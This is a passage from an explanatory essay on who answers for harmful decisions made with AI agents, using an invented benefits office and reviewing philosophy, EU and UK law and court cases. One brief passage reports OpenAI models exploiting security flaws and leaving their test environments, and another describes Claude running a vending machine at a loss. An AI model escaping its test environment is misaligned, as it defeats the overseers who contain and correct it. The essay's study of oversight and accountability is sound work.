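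Analysis time is harder to control. Audita's search took under a second with eight possible causes and about a minute with 14, roughly doubling with each added cause. At that rate, 24 would take nearly 18 hours. Hugging Face had to reconstruct 17,600 actions by its attacker and used an AI model to help, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. For an incident of that size, investigators would have to narrow down the possible causes before they could run an exact calculation.

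The objection about surveillance is more serious, because an inquiry needs to know how the caseworker reached her decision. As with planted errors, managers could use the log to rate staff, and rating them by speed would encourage the hasty approvals that the log is meant to help expose. Shi and DiFranzo recommend collecting only what a dispute requires, restricting access by role, and deleting records after a fixed period unless someone contests the decision. The office could also record her working conditions rather than her every movement. A record of the documents on her screen, the length of her queue and the time available would help an inquiry, and it might help her too by showing that she had little chance of catching the error.

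Some logs go unread even when they contain a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. More logging would not have helped unless somebody had the job of acting on the logs. In the invented office, a named official could be required to open the record after every successful appeal, find out which part of the chain led to the suspension, and look for other claimants with the same problem. Some people never appeal, so the official would also need to read a random sample of uncontested suspensions.

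## Who should answer when no single part made the decision?

Even a complete record of the back-pay case might show only that each part of the chain left the real decision to another part. The office still stopped the payment, and the claimant can reasonably ask who has to answer for that.

### The problem of many hands

The question is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought both usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

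In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson examines the excuses that officials give, all of which could arise in the invented office. The caseworker might say that any colleague would have confirmed the suspension if she hadn't. If that excuses her, it would excuse every colleague too, and nobody would be responsible even though somebody confirmed the suspension. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do the same. The degree of responsibility treats an 11–0 vote similarly.

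The supplier might say it could not have known that this employer would pay three months' wages at once. Thompson's reply is that people can be held responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they could not have foreseen the particular one. People on benefits often receive irregular pay, so a mistake of this kind was probable.

Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson uses Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. With 550 cases a week, the caseworker could hurry or let the queue grow. Her managers are responsible for limiting her options, but she is still responsible for what she did within those limits.

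This search finds more responsible people than the four parties' replies to the claimant suggested, but Thompson admits that it has limits. A payslip missing from a screen and a hurried click seem trivial compared with more than 18,000 wrongful suspensions a year. Even if an inquiry found every fault, together they would seem too small for the harm.

Thompson would make named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would look for structural defects and correct them or recommend corrections, and if they failed, everyone would know whom to blame for the next disaster. They must be independent and know the organisation well, but these requirements conflict because much of the useful knowledge comes from years of friendship with insiders. Thompson also concedes that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people.

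Thompson thinks that an inquiry should still name individuals. The commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks published a 567-page report and deliberately blamed nobody. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have split the commission. Thompson accepts that this political calculation was understandable but argues that such a report is a poor guide for later decision-makers. If the invented office's managers concluded only that "the process failed", no one would learn which choices to make differently.

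### Bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the list for machine learning and argues that all four barriers have grown.

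The problem of many hands now extends to companies further up the supply chain. A supplier may build its product on another company's general-purpose model, and if that company never said clearly what the model was for, both may share the blame for a bad result. It can also be unclear who is owed an explanation. Suppose the hypothetical agent makes more mistakes about people with irregular wages. Does the office owe an explanation to all of them, because they all faced a higher risk, or only to those who lost a payment?

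Developers have long described bugs as unavoidable in software. In 1996 this was often a way to dodge blame, but the claim is more plausible for machine learning, because a statistical model always makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can call each wrong diagnosis one of the errors they predicted. The benefits agent's supplier could likewise say that the decision in the claimant's case was one of the 500 errors it expected that week. That would explain why some claimants lost their payments, but not why the office accepted 500 errors a week or made them so hard to reverse.

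Once people blame the computer, they tend to stop looking for the humans responsible. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is a cause of the death, but it has no intentions. Ownership without liability means a company keeps the rights to its software but uses its terms of service to disclaim liability for the harm the software does.

### A decision that nobody supports

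Even a panel of careful people can produce a decision that most of them reject. Suppose three reviewers are considering whether to suspend a claimant's payment, which the office may do only if it overpaid her and the overpayment was her fault.

| | Was she overpaid? | Was she at fault? | Should the office suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
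| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's judgements are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the office counts votes on the two conditions and applies the rule, it suspends the payment against the judgement of two of its three reviewers. If it counts votes on the suspension itself, it keeps paying someone whom majorities of its reviewers found to be overpaid and at fault.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that, for questions connected like these, no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each reviewer, gives all reviewers equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

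An oversight architecture can go further and give each condition to a different checker. A program combines the answers, and nobody considers the whole question. In the back-pay case, one checker might ask whether the claimant's income was above the limit, and the tax record shows it was. Another might ask whether she failed to report a rise in income, and the file contains no report. The program treats both conditions as met and suspends the payment. Anyone who considered both questions together might have wondered whether her salary had risen at all.

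Dividing the conditions among several checkers also hides uncertainty. Suppose a suspension depends on five conditions, and a different checker assesses each one, answering yes when it is at least 80% sure. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 33% (0.8⁵). In that case, the suspension would probably be wrong even though every checker had met its standard.

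The office could reduce the problem by also asking one reviewer, or a majority of them, whether the claimant should lose her payment. It would suspend the payment only if the conditions and the overall judgement both supported suspension. It would sometimes struggle to explain why it was still paying someone, but that seems a smaller fault than stopping a payment most of its reviewers would have continued.

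### The responsibility gap

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that people normally hold the operator responsible when a car works as specified, and the manufacturer responsible when its badly fitted brakes fail. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that machines that learn fit neither case. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what the machine will do, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame.

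Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI can create four responsibility gaps, only one of which Matthias described. The right-hand column of the table applies these gaps to the invented office.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Doubtful, because several people made avoidable mistakes |
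| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part to those affected | The caseworker cannot explain how the agent read the tax record |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens and their representatives | Managers cannot say how many suspensions were wrong, or why |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent such harm and are able and motivated to do it | Nobody has the job of looking for other claimants with back pay |

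Separating the gaps helps because a remedy for one can leave the others open. If the managers dismissed the caseworker, they would have someone to blame, but they still could not explain the agent's mistake or prevent the next one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new law or technical tool will be enough. They also reject the fatalist view that the problem cannot be solved and the deflationist view that it is not a real problem.

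### Is there a gap at all?

The case against worrying about responsibility gaps is reasonable. According to *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a survey of the debate, some philosophers doubt that AI creates such gaps, and others accept that it does but see little reason for concern. Daniel Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in a 2021 paper that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, so there is no gap.

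In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs argues that pessimists about responsibility gaps have not made clear when a gap occurs and that, if one does occur, they need to say why it is bad.

The challenge about when gaps occur is hard to answer in the back-pay case. Someone kept payslips off the caseworker's screen, someone gave her 550 cases a week, and someone approved an agent that was wrong one time in 20. People in their position might prefer to talk about a gap. The office would have a real culpability gap only if the supplier had tested its agent on one-off payments, the screen had shown every relevant document, and the caseworker had been given time to read them. Then, if an employer wrongly recorded back pay as salary, the claimant could lose her benefit without anyone in the chain having done wrong.

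Königs can then ask what would be so bad about that, since people suffer many harms for which nobody is to blame, and society could still compensate the claimant. This is a good reply if the worry is only about finding a culprit. But the office is a public body that used its power to take away her income, so she has a claim to know why and to have the decision corrected, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Königs's challenge therefore weakens the concern about public accountability much less. The lack of active responsibility also does harm, because the same mistake will keep happening until someone has the job of preventing it.

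Nyholm and Lang offer another reply in a paper on healthcare AI whose workings doctors cannot inspect. They hold that the gaps are real and cause serious moral problems if nobody deals with them. They propose that the people involved volunteer to take some responsibility for outcomes that are not, strictly speaking, their fault. A doctor might do this for a patient she knows. In the benefits office, all four parties have already declined, so the managers would have to make taking responsibility a term of somebody's job before the agent starts work.

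### Moral crumple zones

When nobody accepts responsibility, the person nearest the failure may be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

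This happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when Uber's own system was driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

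The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Vasquez bore some of the blame, and Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. But punishing Vasquez did nothing to correct Uber's arrangement, in which one person had to watch a car that usually needed no help. People's attention lapses in that kind of task.

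The benefits office could ask whether most caseworkers with the same screen and queue would also have confirmed the suspension. If so, blaming this caseworker would not fix the cause. In the software experiments, people missed between 61% and 86% of the errors that nothing drew attention to, so most caseworkers would probably have confirmed it too.

### Matching responsibility to control

The usual safeguard against crumple zones is to match a person's responsibility to her control over the outcome. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) makes this a rule for engineers: "Assign responsibility only where control exists." The book distinguishes an effective gate, where a reviewer's refusal changes what the system can do next, from an advisory review, where the system can record her refusal and carry on. A reviewer who can only advise should answer for the quality of her advice,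 but not for the action.

The invented caseworker can stop a suspension by refusing it, but her control is limited by what she can see and how much time she has. Langer and Sterz's conditions for effective oversight include access to the relevant facts and sufficient control. By that standard, she answers for failing to ask an obvious question if she had time to ask it. The manager who designed the screen and set the workload answers for most of the rest.

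If an organisation applies the principle too simply, anyone could escape responsibility by giving up control. A manager who stopped reading the weekly reports would have less to answer for than one who read them. Thompson closes this loophole by refusing to excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance. The power to change the arrangement also has to count as control. The manager had that power even though he never saw the claimant's file, because he could have put the payslip on the screen at any time.

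### Meaningful human control

Control needs a definition, and the best-known candidate, "meaningful human control," came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The phrase spread through United Nations talks, although governments and scholars never agreed on its exact meaning.

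Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in 2018. They drew on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an act if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions for an automated system:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
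- Tracing: at least one person in its design or operation understands what the system can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

The office can test for tracking by relabelling the claimant's payment as arrears and rerunning her file, this time through the whole chain. If the suspension still goes through, the chain does not track the fact that matters most.

A system can also follow the immediate reasons for an action and miss the larger ones. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. New Zealand's social development ministry failed in a similar way when its suspensions followed the legislation as written, but tens of thousands of people wrongly lost payments.

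Tracking also requires a choice about whose reasons count. If the invented office's managers cared only about saving money, a system that stopped every payment the office could get away with stopping would track their reasons very well. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp therefore argues that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, which may differ from their actual motives. Baum and colleagues tie those reasons to a person's role. A benefits office manager's job requires him to care about claimants' hardship, whatever his private views.

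The office would probably fail the tracing condition too. The supplier understands the agent but not benefits law. The manager knows the law but doesn't understand the agent, and the caseworker has had no chance to learn how it reads a tax record. Together they may know everything needed, but the condition requires one person who knows enough. An official with Thompson's design responsibility could be that person if the supplier agreed to explain its product.

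These conditions give the office a demanding standard for deciding whether to use the agent. They are less useful to someone the agent has already harmed. If the system failed both conditions, the claimant would learn that the office should not have been running it, but not who owes her an explanation.

### Answering without fault

Strict moral answerability is meant to address her question. People are strictly answerable when they owe an account even though they did nothing wrong, just as some legal offences need no proof of intention or negligence. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener developed the idea, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply it to AI agents.

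The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that there may be nothing to answer for. On his view, people are answerable for an outcome only if it reflects their judgement, so that they could sensibly revise how they decide. They must also have had a chance to respond to the reasons against what they did. Suppose the office had taken every reasonable precaution but the employer had recorded back pay as salary. The manager would have no policy to revise, and he could not have spotted the error in that file.

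Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing harm, but distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The manager had no chance to catch this error when it happened, though he had a chance beforehand to take precautions against wrongful suspensions in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons. Since his job obliged him to guard against this type of harm, he has to answer when it occurs.

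He can answer with a justification, arguing that the office did nothing wrong, or with an excuse, admitting a fault but arguing that blame would be unfair, perhaps because nobody could have known. He could also deny that the office caused the loss, or show that preventing it was outside his role. If none of these is true, he can acknowledge the wrong and apologise. The claimant still has a right to an answer even if the engineers cannot reconstruct what the agent did.

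Strict answerability suits the claimant better than a search for a culprit, because she can demand an answer before anyone has settled who was at fault. Leibo and colleagues doubt that naming an owner for every AI system will be enough, because owners may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their systems did. Under strict answerability, that argument might spare an owner blame, but he would still have to explain himself.

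Too many people may be answerable. Baum and colleagues argue that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The manager and the supplier can therefore each be fully answerable for the same suspension. But the claimant has already heard from four parties, each of which referred her to another. Baum and colleagues regard the order in which people must answer as a manageable governance problem. The office could deal with it by answering her itself within a fixed time and getting whatever it needs from the supplier, so that she never has to contact the supplier herself.

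Their account also still needs to be extended to institutions such as the office. They treat compensation and repair as separate questions, so the office could satisfy the demand for an answer with an explanation and still leave the claimant without her money.

### The organisation as a responsible agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit offer a way to include the institution among those who answer for a decision. They argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgements and goals, acts on them and keeps them reasonably consistent. Part of their argument is the discursive dilemma: a group cannot always follow its members' majority views on every question and remain consistent, so it sometimes has to adopt a judgement that belongs to the group even though most members reject it.

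They hold such a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the choice and get the evidence needed to make it, and controls what it does. The benefits office meets these conditions better than any of its parts do. It decides whether people receive an income, its files contain the payslip that the caseworker never saw, and it writes the rules that the checkers follow.

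Pettit gives a practical reason for blaming the group as well as its members. If only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that their group did serious harm while each of them had a good excuse. The office's chain comes close to such an arrangement, though nobody planned it.

Thompson thinks it matters little whether organisations are moral agents, because a government can fine or condemn them either way. He objects to holding only the organisation responsible, since this treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a related dispute over how to blame a group without being unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. Fining a public office could also be unjust to people outside it, because other claimants might lose money if the fine came out of the benefits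 budget.

If an office can be a responsible agent without being a person, perhaps an AI system can be one too. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating some AI systems as legal persons for limited purposes. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. They mainly have in mind agents that keep running after their owners have died or hidden behind shell companies. The benefits agent has a known supplier and a known user, so it doesn't need to answer in their place. Making it answer would let them use it as a scapegoat, the problem Nissenbaum described. An agent is also hard to punish, because someone can copy it and run the copy under a new name.

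The office should therefore give the claimant her explanation and restore her payment, since it made the decision in List and Pettit's sense and can reverse it. Inside the office, one named official should answer for finding the other people with back pay and getting the payslip onto the caseworker's screen. The caseworker should answer only for what she could have noticed on her screen in the time her queue allowed.

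## Whom does the law hold to account?

The claimant with back pay may have a strong moral case for an explanation, but a court or regulator can require one only if a legal rule identifies who owes it to her. Lawmakers can assign responsibility by putting duties on whoever builds or runs the checks, defining which step in a chain counts as the decision, making somebody pay for harm, or requiring an organisation to name a responsible person before anything goes wrong.

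### Duties to build and staff the checks

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used to assess for a public authority whether people qualify for benefits, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits. If the invented office were in the EU, its AI agent would therefore be high-risk. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the one that uses it the deployer.

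| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system automatically logs events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation | The supplier builds logging into the agent |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The supplier gives the caseworker the means to question a proposal |
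| 26 | Deployer | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Managers train the caseworker and let her refuse |

These logs might not be enough to explain the back-pay case. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of what a reviewer saw, so the logs could omit that the payslip was missing from the caseworker's screen. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

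Article 14 also bars deployers of biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities. The two people may still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred photographs.

Article 14 requires the provider of every high-risk system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. That is a modest demand, given how many errors people missed in the software experiments. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An office could give its caseworker a warning about automation bias and a stop button without checking whether she ever uses the button.

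These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect six days earlier. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the postponed duties include logging and human oversight. It explains that the delay gives the EU time to finish technical standards and guidance, and member states time to set up enforcement authorities.

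Lewis Silkin refers readers to guidance on classifying high-risk systems, but in July Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still advised providers to plan for standards "as they become available". The Act presumes that a provider complies with its requirements if it follows the official standards that cover them. Until such a standard exists for human oversight, providers have to work out for themselves what makes it effective.

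Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. The invented office's supplier could therefore be fined for a badly designed screen, while the office was not fined for giving the caseworker 550 cases a week.

### Which step counts as the decision?

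The claimant would already have some protection under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that the person explicitly consents to, that are necessary for a contract, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need to rely on such a law.

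In the invented office, 9,450 of the 10,000 weekly suspensions take effect without a person seeing them, so they are clearly automated decisions. A caseworker decides the other 550, which makes it harder to judge whether they count as automated.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar chain in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

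The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had made no decision. The claimant in the invented office met the same problem when each party told her that another had decided her case.

Suppose the office also had a monitor that flagged payments for suspension, and a caseworker suspended 97 of every 100 payments it flagged. On the Court's reasoning, the flag could be the decision even though the caseworker made the suspension. The office's existing monitor instead delays the suspensions it flags. A caseworker who nearly always confirms suspensions is therefore following the agent's proposal, which could itself be the decision.

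The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement with the monitor isn't decisive by itself, since the monitor may usually be right. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the caseworker also followed wrong flags that the office had planted, her involvement would be hard to call meaningful. UK law similarly treats a decision as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

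SCHUFA was legally responsible for its own scoring. If the agent's supplier only processes claimants' data on the office's instructions, Article 22 would normally apply to the office instead. The SCHUFA ruling would apply more easily to a supplier that ran its own risk-scoring service and sold the scores to several offices.

A later ruling, C-203/22 (February 2025), sets out what explanation people can demand. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could help. The company had to show any information it claimed was a trade secret to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides'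 interests.

In the back-pay case, the office could say that the claimant would have kept her benefit if the agent had counted one month's wages instead of three. This would reveal the mistake even if nobody could explain everything that happened inside the model.

Under these rules, the claimant may have fewer rights if a person reviews her case properly. Once human involvement is meaningful, Article 22 no longer applies, and she may also lose the right to an explanation that depends on it. That gives offices a reason to add a reviewer and overstate the reviewer's role. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap by covering decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a person makes them. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In practice, this right may not be available until the postponed rules that define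 which systems are high-risk take effect.

### Who pays for the harm?

The organisation that used the system is often the easiest to sue, because the injured person dealt with it directly. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline refused him the money because its policy did not allow this.

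Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave. A tribunal in British Columbia took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The case also involved only one company and one chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility among several checkers.

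*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied without success for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that he began to suspect automated screening when he received a rejection in the middle of the night on a weekend. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

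Workday replied that it only supplied software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning that it had carried out a task on their behalf. She found that he had plausibly alleged that employers had handed part of the hiring decision to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. A supplier whose program only applied an employer's fixed rules would be harder to sue on this basis.

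In the latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin let most of the challenged claims proceed and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* adds that many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs outside California. Their claims under Californian law survived because they alleged that Workday had designed, trained and run the software from its headquarters there.

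Workday denies discriminating. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that Workday's customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools make no hiring decisions. In the invented example, the agent's supplier told the claimant much the same. More than three years after Mobley sued, Lin has not ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the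 product was defective.

The directive also deals with the problem of many hands. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also made a mistake. If the agent's proposal were a defect that caused damage covered by the directive, the supplier could not pay the claimant less because the caseworker had confirmed the proposal.

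But the directive would probably not cover the claimant's main loss. It applies to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, and does not cover a missing payment on its own. She might have a better claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial loss caused by unlawful processing of personal data. To avoid liability, the office would have to prove that it was not in any way responsible. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

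California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, instead bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with others, including other companies. None of the four parties in the back-pay case relied on the agent's autonomy, so AB 316 would have little effect on their replies.

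### Naming someone in advance

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires British financial firms to set out each senior manager's responsibilities in a written statement before anything goes wrong. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can take action against her, but it must show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* points out that she can be accountable for AI even if her statement never mentions it, because she answers for the whole function.

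A case unrelated to AI shows how this works with an outside supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly.

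The regime applies to AI without new rules. On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples are 20 short case studies that create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Senior managers do not have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to question how their staff use AI.

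The examples of poor practice resemble the invented office. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would oversee them. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, although the firms remained accountable for the outsourced services.

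The FCA also warns firms not to rely too heavily on a human in the loop. If a person has to keep preventing bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or its use. Before hiring another caseworker, the invented office would ask why its agent makes 500 mistakes a week. In November the regulator applied the same division of responsibility to AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when a third party supplies the system.

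Finding fault after a failure can take a long time, and the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. Making a manager answerable beforehand gives her a reason to put the payslip on the caseworker's screen while the change is still easy. It also lets investigators know whom to question first. But it does not guarantee quick consequences, since Abarca was fined five years after the failed migration.

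Managers may object that this only moves the moral crumple zone up the hierarchy. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that holding managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is too burdensome, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding. Davidson's *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (2026) reports that legal experts asked the FCA in January to clarify when managers would be liable for AI failures.

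The complaint is partly fair, because "reasonable steps" is vague and a supplier may change its model without telling the manager. But a senior manager normally has more control than a caseworker. She can delay a launch, insist on notice of changes or refuse to use a system that nobody can explain to her. The requirement to take reasonable steps also protects a manager who did her job well and still had a bad outcome. The greater danger may be that she collects paperwork to prove she was careful.

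### Do these rules fit AI agents?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act fits agents poorly because it assumes that a system has clear limits when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each organisation in the supply chain has a distinct role. But an agent can use new tools, change its plans over a long task and depend on several companies at once.

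One example is a vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked for them and at one point proposed to deliver goods in person. A later version performed better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The problem was a pattern of poor decisions over weeks.

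They also object to which agents the Act covers. Most agents count as AI systems, but many are not high-risk. In the invented office, an agent that only wrote letters to claimants might fall outside the high-risk category because it would not assess anyone's eligibility. It could still cause a wrongful suspension by sending a request for documents to an old address.

The office could also become the provider itself under Article 25 if it bought a general office assistant and began using it to decide benefit cases. It would then take on the duties for logging and design, but might not have the information to carry them out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen such knowledge gaps between the companies that build the model, those that build the system around it and those that use it. They do not think requiring providers to disclose more would solve the problem.

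They also criticise the Act for requiring human overseers to supervise systems meant to work largely without people. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it less clear which of them should act. They add that governments struggle to pay for the necessary technical expertise.

Other lawyers think existing law has most of the necessary tools. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in a 2024 article that AI agents create risks as human agents do, but have no intentions. Courts can hold the people who build and use them to objective standards such as reasonable care, which don't depend on what the AI intended. In the Moffatt decision, for example, the tribunal applied ordinary rules about careless statements and needed no special law for chatbots.

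British financial regulators largely share this confidence. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* reports that an FCA-commissioned review of AI in retail finance concluded in July 2026 that the regulatory framework was still fit for purpose. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI. He added that Parliament might eventually have to change which AI advice is regulated.

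This is better evidence for finance than for other fields. Financial firms need permission to operate, have a specialist regulator and must name responsible managers. The benefits office has none of these. Even in finance, the FCA wants to develop a framework for AI agents that covers their identity, what they have authority to do and who is accountable for them. Its rules on reporting major incidents will also extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support human decisions. The existing rules have therefore had little testing on agents that act alone.

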